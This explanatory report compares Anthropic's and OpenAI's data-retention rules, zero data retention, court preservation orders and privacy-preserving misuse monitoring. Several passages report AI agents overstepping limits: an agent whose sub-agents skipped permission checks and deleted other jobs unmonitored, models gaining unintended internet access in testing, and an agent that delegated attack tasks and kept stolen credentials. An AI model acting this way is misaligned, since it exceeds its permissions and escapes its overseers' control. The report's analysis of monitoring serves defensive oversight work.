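Anthropic needs different records for different attacks on its list. Most failed attempts at best-of-N jailbreaking would presumably trigger a classifier, and Anthropic keeps classifier results even under ZDR, so it could detect the attacker by counting flags, without any stored text. Text would still help Anthropic find out which version worked and fix the classifier. The espionage campaign is harder to detect, because there are no flags to count if every request looks innocent.

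Anthropic wrote in September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that it could not detect sophisticated misuse by analysing each interaction separately and discarding it at once. If that is right, someone has to keep records for a while, though not necessarily the provider. The main reason to choose the provider is that it can compare activity across customers. A group that works through accounts at five companies might look unremarkable to each of them. An attacker who opened an account in his own name also cannot be relied on to review his logs and report his own misuse.

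The rule does not give Anthropic this wider view on every route. AWS warned customers in its launch announcement, quoted on Hacker News, that data they agreed to retain would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". By July, Anthropic stated on its policy page that retained Bedrock data stays in AWS, and AWS now says it does not share prompts and outputs from Fable 5.2 with Anthropic. If so, Anthropic cannot compare a suspicious Bedrock customer with one on its own API. AWS could search for patterns among its own customers, but if an attacker used both routes, each company would hold only part of the evidence.

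Two incidents in the August risk report show how old transcripts can help an investigator. In one, contractors' chats ran for eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that switched off the classifiers also stopped their flags from being recorded. A company that had stored only safety scores would have had nothing to examine. Anthropic had kept the text, but a 30-day limit would have left it with only about the last month of those chats. The case therefore supports keeping text for longer than Anthropic asked of its customers.

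In the other incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. None of this was monitored. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. Both incidents happened in Anthropic's internal or contractor traffic, so they are weak evidence of how often a provider would need customers' records.

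Stored records are also useful only once someone searches them. Anthropic found the three break-ins by searching old transcripts in July, but thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the search came only after the company's models had gained unintended internet access 141,006 times in testing.

### Fewer false alarms

Anthropic also said that the records would help it identify and reduce false positives. Fable 5's cautious classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they sent most requests about biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, so they would have affected biologists far more often.

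A classifier's developers can learn from a wrong decision only if they have the text that led to it. With stored conversations, they can find groups of harmless requests that the classifier keeps flagging and test a new version on the same traffic before releasing it. They could do much of this with volunteers' data, or with the consumer conversations Anthropic already stores. But those samples might omit the specialised work that businesses do, and a drug company's requests probably look different from a student's. Anthropic's launch post gives no estimate of how much the business data would help.

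Human reviewers can also clear individual false alarms. The customers Anthropic consulted before its September announcement did not generally dispute this, but many wanted the reviewer to be one of their own employees.

### The limits Anthropic offered

Anthropic promised to use the retained data only for safety and not to train new Claude models on it. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* (lebovic, 2026) preserves the 9 June wording of the other limits. Employees could open a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. The approved reviewers used tools that prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading the text, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required keeping it.

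Eligible organisations could also manage their own encryption keys and add audit logs showing Anthropic's access. A customer who controls the key can normally withdraw it, making the stored text unreadable. But Anthropic's software can only search for misuse in readable text, so the key has to be available during monitoring.

By July Anthropic had loosened some of the wording, and the current page keeps the looser version. Flagging is now only one example of when a person may read a conversation, and "serious harm" has become "harm". Anthropic also removed the mentions of written requests and of tools that block copying. It used to exempt data from deletion if the data was part of a safety investigation, and now it exempts data that automated systems have flagged. Anthropic says such cases are rare. But when misuse is rare, most flags are wrong, so many of the conversations it keeps for longer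 may belong to innocent customers. Anthropic's separate list of covered models still refers to safety investigations, so its pages describe the exception in two different ways.

These edits matter to a compliance officer who has to show exactly what a supplier promised, though they do not prove that Anthropic handles the data differently. The original page also linked to a technical white paper, but Anthropic's current policy page does not. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This Before Using*, identifies the paper as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), the paper explains how Anthropic uses and protects the data and when it keeps data beyond 30 days.

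Lutkus, a cybersecurity lawyer, noticed that Anthropic said it had "instituted" logging of all human access, and asked whether anyone had tracked such access before. Anthropic may have meant only that it had built a new log for business traffic that it previously did not store.

None of these limits protects stored text from a court order. Anthropic's exception for legal duties would cover an order like the one OpenAI received in The New York Times's lawsuit. Forrester, an analyst firm, raised a separate concern about governments. It noted that the 30-day period matched the one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility were now closely related. But as Forrester describes it, that order covers access to models, not customers' prompts, so the matching number is weak evidence of a connection.

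### Who had to change their settings

The rule made no difference to people on Claude's consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The same was true of companies that used Claude's chat app or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, under an enterprise plan with standard retention. Ordinary API customers also had nothing to configure. Only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had a decision to make, and this applied to the direct API, Claude Code on an enterprise plan and cloud platforms.

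Customers did not have to give up ZDR everywhere. On the direct API, an administrator could turn on retention for one workspace, a separate area within the company's account, and leave the others unchanged. On Microsoft Foundry, a ZDR customer needed a second Azure subscription. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS blocked requests to Fable 5 unless the customer had chosen a setting for provider data sharing. In Claude Code, programmers in a ZDR organisation found Fable 5 missing from the model list or greyed out, and Anthropic's servers rejected requests for it regardless of the software's settings.

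This arrangement let a company use Fable 5 for work such as public marketing text while its legal department kept using an older model. But the company now had to make sure that nobody pasted a confidential contract into the wrong workspace.

### The objection from regulated firms

Many companies had bought ZDR because they had promised their own clients that no outside firm would keep their data. Forrester pointed out that the new rule overrode agreements customers had negotiated, and that they could not opt out while using the new models. Lutkus warned lawyers, doctors and financial firms that Anthropic's access controls, however good, were not the same as storing nothing. Lawyers have to protect privileged communications with clients and, under the American Bar Association's model rules, understand the risks of the technology. Lutkus therefore argued that a change to a supplier's retention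 policy had become a compliance matter.

Legal restrictions vary. US health privacy law, for example, allows some outside companies to hold patient data, but requires a contract called a business associate agreement. Anthropic offers this agreement to some healthcare customers, and its *Covered Models* (2026) directs them to a list of the configurations in which they may use covered models. For many firms, the obstacle was probably their contracts and internal rules. Anthropic later reported that a company adding another trusted data vendor has to notify all its customers, revise contracts and arrange its own audits. Some firms also handle material that only specially cleared employees may see, such as drug-safety reports or inside financial information. For these firms, an Anthropic reviewer opening even one flagged conversation could be a breach.

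The rule could also affect a company through its software suppliers. Forrester warned that any supplier could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight, before its customers had assessed the change. A law firm that had never chosen Fable 5 might then have its client documents stored for 30 days because its research tool had switched to the model.

In June, Anthropic responded by limiting the rule to a few models, restricting access to the stored text and letting customers keep ZDR on everything else. It published supportive statements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. These terms satisfied firms that could separate their sensitive work. For a bank that wanted the strongest model for work it could not let Anthropic store, Anthropic's only advice was to use an older model.

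In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It saw real risks to its commercial success, especially if competitors did not follow, but considered the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic probably believes this argument, since it was willing to risk losing business, but that does not show that keeping records with the provider for 30 days was the only adequate design. On 1 September, less than three months after the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, particularly in regulated industries, had found the rule difficult. Stripe is now also among the companies endorsing the planned replacement, under which it will keep the conversation logs in its own AWS environment.

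### What the rule covers now

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* treated the September announcement as a reversal. The change was narrower than that. As of December 2026, 30 days remains the default minimum for all covered models, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic has designated six:

| Date of designation | General sale | Approved partners only |
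|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

Eligible customers can now use the three Fable models with ZDR, but only for their own internal business applications and only until they move to the replacement system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider contacts those who qualify, and others can ask to be considered. Some companies that build products on Claude may extend the option to their own business customers under terms they agree with Anthropic. The live classifiers and the usage policy still apply, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the option, for instance after misuse. The option does not cover the Mythos models.

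Anthropic's temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of its argument. If nobody could safely use Fable 5 without stored traffic, the company should not have exempted selected customers before the replacement system was ready. Anthropic may reasonably think a large bank is less likely than an anonymous account to plan an attack, but the bank's API keys can still be stolen. Until the replacement is in place, Anthropic won't have the stored text it said it needed to notice such misuse.

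## The case for the provider keeping no content

Supporters of zero data retention (ZDR) would rather the provider kept no copy of a conversation than protected one with encryption, access logs and deletion schedules. If the provider has no copy, an intruder cannot steal it, an employee cannot open it, and a court cannot order the provider to hand it over. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that, for a law firm, hospital or bank, a supplier that promises not to train on the client's data is different from one that does not have the data.

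In June 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the private questions for 30 days. Anthropic had promised not to train on stored text and may well have kept that promise, but the questions would have become useless as a secret test if they had leaked even once.

### Confidentiality in law, medicine and banking

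Harvey (2026), which sells AI software to law firms, offered Fable 5 on the day of its release but required customers to opt in. It warned them that Anthropic would store their documents and might review them, which departed from commitments in Harvey's existing customer agreements. Firms that did not opt in gave up some capability, since Fable 5 had just set a record on Harvey's test of complex legal tasks, scoring 13.3% against 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 launch* nonetheless expected lawyers to rule out using the model for client work. Microsoft, which sells Claude to its own customers, restricted its employees' use of the model while its legal and compliance teams reviewed the data handling, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*.

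Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer from disclosure to an opponent, is a weaker argument for ZDR than it first appears. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge (Rakoff, 2026) ruled in February 2026 that privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude from government inspection. The defendant had used a consumer account without his lawyers' involvement. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, explains that the judge relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, which lets the company collect data, train on it and disclose it to government authorities. The article criticises this reasoning because law firms already store privileged files with cloud companies and keep the privilege if the vendor takes reasonable steps to protect confidentiality.

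Anthropic's *Using Claude for Legal Work* makes the same comparison with cloud storage. It lists later decisions, including *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, in which courts protected litigation work prepared with AI. If those courts are right, a lawyer needs a supplier with a duty of confidentiality, but that supplier may still store text. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and none of the decisions comes from an appeals court.

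Courts can also attach conditions to the use of AI tools. The protective order in *Morgan*, reproduced by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026), bars the parties from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on it, limits disclosure to others and lets the party have it deleted on request. A firm under that order could probably use a service with ordinary retention, but it would first need to know whether the provider would delete a stored prompt before the 30 days were up.

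HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not require ZDR either. Anthropic offers healthcare customers an arrangement called HIPAA readiness, under which it can store patient data with encryption, access controls and audit logs. Anthropic describes this as an alternative to ZDR and tells organisations with patient data that they do not need both. But when a programmer uses Claude Code with an ordinary API key, Anthropic's healthcare agreement applies only if the organisation has ZDR.

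So the case for ZDR in these professions depends less on the law than on promises to patients and clients and the damage a leak would do. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to customers with financial records. Banks also hold inside information that few people are allowed to see.

### The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT and API logs

The clearest test of a provider's promise to delete came in the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs to look for copies of their articles. In January 2025 the court refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but on 13 May the magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang,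 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

Three days later Wang refused to reconsider. She repeated a hypothetical from the January hearing, in which a ChatGPT user gets around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the searches.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the plaintiffs could sample the tens of billions of conversations it already kept. It read the plaintiffs' own position as implying that at least 99.994% of the extra data was irrelevant to their claims. OpenAI also argued that the paywall theory made no sense for the API, where all stored logs expired after 30 days, so customers could not pick out incriminating requests to delete. The court still kept the API logs under the order. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they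 were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists who was affected by the preservation order: people on the ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without ZDR. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API traffic under ZDR were not affected. The court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded Enterprise customers. OpenAI does store their conversations, so a different judge could have ruled otherwise. The ZDR customers did not need a ruling to exclude them, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

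This is strong evidence for ZDR, particularly for businesses. A legal research service that used the API with default settings had no part in the dispute, yet OpenAI kept its clients' queries because a newspaper was suing OpenAI. Those logs would normally have been deleted after 30 days, the same period that Anthropic now sets for its covered models. If a court stops the deletions, logs kept under a 30-day limit accumulate.

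Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, thought the order put OpenAI at a serious competitive disadvantage because API customers might move to providers whose retention promises the order did not override. But any provider that keeps logs can face a similar demand. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* notes that Anthropic was willing to produce five million user conversations in a separate case.

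OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 named websites, most of them news sites, wherever the users were.

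The stipulation sets no date for destroying the older material. OpenAI says this material dates from April to September 2025, presumably because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still waiting to be removed when the order arrived. A small legal and security team has access to it. An American who deleted a chat in June 2025 could not make OpenAI erase it.

The known harm to API customers was that their data was kept past its scheduled deletion. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that in May the judge repeatedly assured OpenAI that the data would not become public. In October, OpenAI said it was not handing the preserved data to anyone at that time.

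ChatGPT users were less fortunate, because the court eventually made OpenAI produce a sample of 20 million conversations. The Times had first asked for 1.4 billion. Stein affirmed the order in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI used a process meant to remove or mask personal details in the chats, and limited what the plaintiffs could copy. In March, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported an order for 88 million more logs, from before OpenAI added a filter against reproducing protected articles and books.

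The dispute over deletion continued in July 2026, when the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had made billions of ChatGPT conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. A provider that stores large amounts of text can evidently be sued for deleting it as well as for keeping it.

### OpenAI's terms for API customers

OpenAI stores two kinds of API data. The first, abuse-monitoring logs, helps it enforce its usage policies and can contain prompts, answers and results derived from them, such as classifier scores. OpenAI can keep these logs beyond the default 30 days if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. The second, "application state", is data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or a queue of requests.

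OpenAI customers can apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR and, if OpenAI approves, use it for a whole organisation or a single project. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps content out of the abuse logs, except in rare cases involving images and files. Every feature remains available, and those that store application state continue to do so. ZDR also keeps content out of the abuse logs, and it stops the main text endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests) from saving answers, even if a request includes an instruction to save them.

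Modified Abuse Monitoring therefore suits a company mainly worried about OpenAI's abuse team holding its text. It offers less protection against a court, because saved answers and files still exist. The only API customers OpenAI listed as unaffected in 2025 were those with ZDR.

Under a term called Safety Retention, OpenAI can also make models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a particular customer, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must first notify the customer in writing. It may then store content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content. OpenAI handles the customer's other traffic as before. Separately, OpenAI may move a customer to its encrypted storage, which staff normally cannot read.

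Safety Retention is much narrower than Anthropic's rule for covered models. Anthropic's rule applies to everyone using those models except selected customers, while OpenAI applies Safety Retention to particular customers and leaves most unaffected. Safety Retention has two weaknesses as a way to investigate an attack. It cannot recover anything the customer sent before the notice, and the notice warns the customer even if they are the attacker.

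### Features and products outside ZDR

Neither company's ZDR covers the features in this table, all of which need the provider to hold data for a while.

| Feature | What OpenAI keeps | What Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Batch jobs | Job data until the customer deletes it | Job data for 29 days |
| Uploaded files | Files until deletion or a set expiry date | Files until deletion or a set expiry date |
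| Agents that the provider hosts | Agent data until deletion | Session transcripts until deletion |
| Conversations saved on the server | The conversation until deletion | An encrypted copy in memory, for at most an hour after last use |

OpenAI also excludes fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own examples) and the document collections that its models can search. Anthropic excludes its connector to outside tools and its code execution tool, whose containers can hold data for up to 30 days.

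Anthropic's API does not block ZDR customers from calling these features, and OpenAI warns that ineligible endpoints may store data even when ZDR is on. A programmer who turns a nightly task into a batch job can therefore take a client's documents outside the agreement without seeing an error. However, once a healthcare organisation turns on HIPAA readiness, Anthropic's API rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature.

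People can also lose the agreement's protection by using a product it does not cover. Anthropic's ordinary ZDR covers eligible API features and Claude Code with a business API key. It does not cover the chat interfaces of the Team and Enterprise plans, Claude for Excel, or the web console where developers try out prompts. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* describes a separate version for Claude Code on Enterprise plans, which Anthropic has to enable for each qualified account. Approval covers one organisation at a time, so a bank that opens a second organisation for a new department has to arrange ZDR again. Individual consumer plans do not qualify at either company; Axios confirms this for ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro.

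### What remains under zero retention

Anthropic still has its classifier results even when a customer uses only covered features. OpenAI's ZDR removes only "customer content" from the abuse logs, so the logs could still include scores and categories. OpenAI also receives limited safety signals from its checks on ZDR traffic.

OpenAI's exception for suspected child abuse images exists because US law requires the company to report apparent cases. Anthropic's exception is broader and lets it keep the content of any flagged session.

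OpenAI's published terms claim no general right of that kind. OpenAI has to notify a ZDR customer before it starts storing flagged text, except in cases of suspected child abuse images. A firm that drafts wills would probably never notice the difference, but it would matter to a firm that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses, because its ordinary prompts look like attacks.

Anthropic's terms also allow any storage that the law requires, and OpenAI would have to obey a court too. The 2025 order did not cover ZDR traffic, but it concerned logs that OpenAI was already creating and then deleting. An order to start recording traffic that a provider had never logged would be a harder test of ZDR, which does not guarantee customers protection against such an order.

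### Investigations, mistaken bans and stolen keys

A provider that keeps no text has trouble investigating a flag, correcting a mistaken ban or recognising someone using a customer's stolen credentials. For the first two problems, OpenAI relies on the records its customers hold. It expects customers to investigate alerts and penalties in their own systems, and lets them share text if they want to appeal or help with an investigation. Its API terms make customers with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, and for any moderation or reporting the law requires of them.

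A bank that logs its employees' prompts can review them more effectively than the provider can. The bank knows who wrote each prompt and which project it belonged to, so its security team might need only an afternoon to settle a question that an outside reviewer could not answer.

It works badly when the customer is careless or dishonest. A customer that has logged nothing has no evidence to contest a ban, and a provider with only a score and a category cannot easily discover its own mistake. If the customer does send logs, the provider has no copy to compare them with, so a guilty customer could leave out the worst parts. Both companies approve ZDR customers individually, which helps somewhat by keeping out attackers who have just opened anonymous accounts. But an approved start-up may serve thousands of people whom neither company has screened.

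Stolen credentials are the hardest case. Suppose a thief copies a law firm's API key and uses it from his own computer. His requests bypass the firm's software, so the firm's logs don't record them. Only the provider receives them, and under ZDR it normally discards the text.

The provider still has metadata and might notice an unfamiliar network address or a jump in volume. The firm might notice that its bill does not match its records. A patient thief can make these signs hard to spot, and unless a live check flagged something, nobody can later establish what he asked the model to do. The argument that customers keep their own logs therefore fails in this case, and Anthropic's argument for retention is strong. ZDR does limit the damage if the firm used only covered features, because the thief cannot then use the key to fetch the firm's old conversations or files from the provider.

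OpenAI does not consider ordinary ZDR enough for its most capable future models, because its existing checks on ZDR traffic assess each interaction separately. They could miss, for example, an agent that carries on after a user has told it to stop. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing to compare interactions without showing its staff the text.

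## The case for records held by the customer and read by machines

Both positions so far have a drawback for the law firm with the stolen API key. Either the provider holds the firm's contracts, or it has no record of the thief's requests. A third arrangement keeps the records in the firm's own storage, or under an encryption key the firm controls, and lets software search them for misuse. The servers that answer the requests send the text to that storage, so the thief's requests should be there even though they never passed through the firm's software.

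Anthropic and OpenAI both moved towards this arrangement in the second half of 2026. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia called such a system entirely feasible, because security teams have worked from derived signals for decades, but expected verification to be the hard part.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The public beta followed in late November.

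Suppose the law firm already rents storage from Amazon. To set up EFS, it chooses a storage area in its own account, picks the encryption key, decides who may open the files and turns on a log of every access. When a lawyer sends Claude a contract, Anthropic still has to process the text to run the model, and the usual live classifiers still check it. The prompt and the answer then go to the firm's storage, in what Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data". Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the transfer is complete.

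That wording allows a temporary copy before the transfer. It is also weaker than some customers' descriptions. Cognition, which makes coding agents, said in Anthropic's announcement that customer data and identities "never leave our side". This can only be true of the stored records, because the model runs on someone else's computers.

Automated systems then read a rolling window of the stored traffic, so old conversations drop out as new ones arrive. The systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen or leaked credentials, and agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, described in Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials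 from one session to the next.

In September, Anthropic did not say how long the window is, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out. The length matters if an attacker spreads the work out over time. An attacker who takes one step every ten days would never have two steps inside a seven-day window, but would usually have three inside a 30-day one.

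When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or responses. The firm's security team can collect the report from the firm's storage or through an API, and add it to the system that already gathers alerts from its other software. Leaving out the text is useful because dozens of analysts may be able to see a bank's security alerts, and most of them probably have no clearance to read about a pending merger. An analyst who needs the conversation has to look it up in the bank's own records, where the bank's access rules apply, and Anthropic does not need to have anyone read it.

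### What customers choose, pay and give up

EFS consists of three controls that a customer can turn on separately: storage in its own account, its own encryption keys, and fully automated review. A company that mainly objects to strangers reading its text could leave the records with Anthropic and turn off human review. None of the controls changes the model's behaviour, the price of the API or its usage limits.

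Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but a customer that uses its own storage pays its cloud company for the space, for reading and writing, and for moving data out. Suppose 1,000 programmers each run ten agent sessions a day, and each session leaves 20 megabytes of text. The company would accumulate

1,000 × 10 × 20 MB = 200 GB a day, or 6,000 GB over 30 days.

At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing these records would cost $120 a month. If the cloud company charged 9 cents per gigabyte leaving its network, and monitoring software outside that network read every record once, transfer fees would add $540 a month. If the software reread the whole 30 days of records every night, those fees would be $16,200. All these figures are invented, but a customer would do well to ask how often the monitor rereads old records and where it runs.

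Customers also lose some features. Anthropic lists them in its API documentation, where it now calls the older arrangement "Legacy ZDR". Under EFS, the API rejects new batch jobs, and Anthropic's hosted agent service does not run sessions. A customer that uses its own encryption key with a covered model cannot use structured outputs, which force Claude's answers into a fixed format. Rejecting batch jobs at least stops programmers from accidentally taking documents outside the agreement that way, though they can still do so through stored files.

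According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also gives up the use of data in EFS to train models or classifiers, so it will have to learn about false alarms from complaints, volunteers or customers outside EFS.

The terms remain unclear about how long customers must keep the records. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* reported in September that customers would store them under their own retention policies. But Anthropic's documentation still describes 30-day retention as a requirement wherever the company offers covered models, so a customer may not be free to delete everything after a week.

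The other concerns Anthropic's right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years even under ZDR. Anthropic classes EFS as a kind of ZDR, so the documentation's passage on this right, read literally, covers EFS too. That is hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic keeps no copy. The passage may predate EFS, but a bank's lawyers would want the contract to settle the matter.

### The two forms of Private Safety Processing

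OpenAI had previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. It has two forms, which differ more than you would expect from their names.

In the first, called ZDR with Private Safety Processing, the customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's software analyses related interactions together. If it finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but even then its staff do not get the text unless the customer chooses to share it.

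The short signal limits what can leak. If OpenAI used 20 categories and four levels of severity, there would be 80 possible alerts, and one alert could carry at most

log₂(80) ≈ 6.3 bits of information,

which is less than a computer normally uses to store a single letter. An alert with a written explanation could reveal much more, even if it quoted nothing. The full alert does not pose the same problem, because it goes to the customer.

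In the second form, OpenAI stores the encrypted content on its own infrastructure. In August OpenAI presented this as an option it was developing for customers, and said the customer would control the keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy. OpenAI's developer documentation now calls it Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off", and describes it differently. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers and then keep those customers' content in its encrypted logs. A company that signed up for ZDR could therefore end up with Private Retention without asking for it.

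The documentation excludes this stored content from human review "unless required by applicable law". OpenAI does not state in that passage who holds the keys. If only the customer could unlock the text, OpenAI would have little use for an exception that lets its staff read it. The exception may exist mainly for suspected child abuse images, but it may also mean that OpenAI could make other text readable under a court order. A customer choosing between the two forms should find out which explanation is correct.

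Private Retention may also store only some content. In describing one of its API services, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review, and that the same policy applies to its main text service. This protects privacy better than a complete archive, but it could make it harder to find attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests, because most of those requests might be neither flagged nor sampled.

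Private Retention also supports fewer services than ZDR. Customers with ZDR can use OpenAI's image generation, speech and embeddings services (embeddings turn text into numbers for searching), but none of these is eligible for Private Retention.

### The designs compared

| | Anthropic: EFS with customer storage | OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | OpenAI: Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is kept | The customer's Amazon or Google storage | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted |
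| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer controls the storage; OpenAI's public terms do not discuss keys separately | The customer, according to the August preview; the current terms do not say |
| What the provider's staff learn | No conversation text; Anthropic has not spelled out whether they see Safety Cases | The alert's category and severity | The alert's category and severity |
| Who reviews the text behind an alert | The customer's staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI's only if the law requires it |
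| Routes | Direct API, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud; Microsoft Foundry to follow | OpenAI's API, for services eligible for ZDR | OpenAI's API, mainly for text |
| Availability in December 2026 | Public beta for eligible organisations | Approved customers who set up their own storage | Customers whom OpenAI notifies in writing |

Anthropic's September announcement also promised support for Claude Code and the Claude Enterprise plan. On Bedrock and on the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic, and the data stays in the cloud company's environment.

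Neither company offers its system to everyone. In *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic asks companies to fill in a form so that it can confirm their eligibility, and warns that the form does not guarantee access. AWS says that customers eligible for EFS have ZDR on Bedrock until 31 December 2026, after which it will retain all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. On the same page, AWS describes customer-managed keys and storage as plans, although Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the routes where the beta is available.

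### How software can read what staff cannot

The monitoring software needs the encryption key, but a company can control who else may use it. Cloud services let a customer give one named program permission to use a key and refuse it to every employee's account. An engineer who opens the stored file then sees only scrambled data.

This stops a curious employee, but it doesn't settle who can change the program. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped shape EFS, said in Anthropic's announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." If Anthropic's engineers released a new version of the detector that also copied conversations to another folder, the bank's key service would still give it access, because it would have the same name and permissions as the old version.

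A provider can make this difficult by requiring several people to approve every change and by keeping a record of each release. Those measures protect the customer from a rogue engineer, but offer much less protection if the company itself changes its mind or a government secretly orders it to change the software.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing addresses part of this problem. Companies normally encrypt data on disk and while it travels over a network, but a computer has to decrypt the data in its memory to work on it. Whoever runs the computer could in principle read the data then. Confidential computing prevents this by using special processors that set aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts that area's memory and blocks access by other programs, the operating system and its administrators.

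The customer also needs to know what is running inside the sealed area. Remote attestation provides this, and for a safety monitor it would work roughly as follows:

1. The provider loads the monitoring program into the sealed area.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built into it.
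4. The customer's key service checks the signature, then compares the hash with that of the version the customer has approved.
5. If they match, the key service releases the decryption key to that program only.

Under this scheme, the detector that copied conversations to another folder would have a different hash, and the bank's key service would refuse it.

Anthropic's September announcement and API documentation do not mention confidential computing or attestation. Neither do OpenAI's August preview and published summary of its two storage arrangements. OpenAI refers customers to a technical white paper and a setup guide for the details of PSP.

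OpenAI has at least been studying these methods. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract of a talk by Tetali for the computing association USENIX, argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, so the company has the expertise. But the abstract calls the field "an open area of exploration" and does not say that PSP uses either technique.

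Other companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, already had systems in production that run models using confidential computing, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The post warns that these systems do not give the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the abuse-monitoring system, among others.

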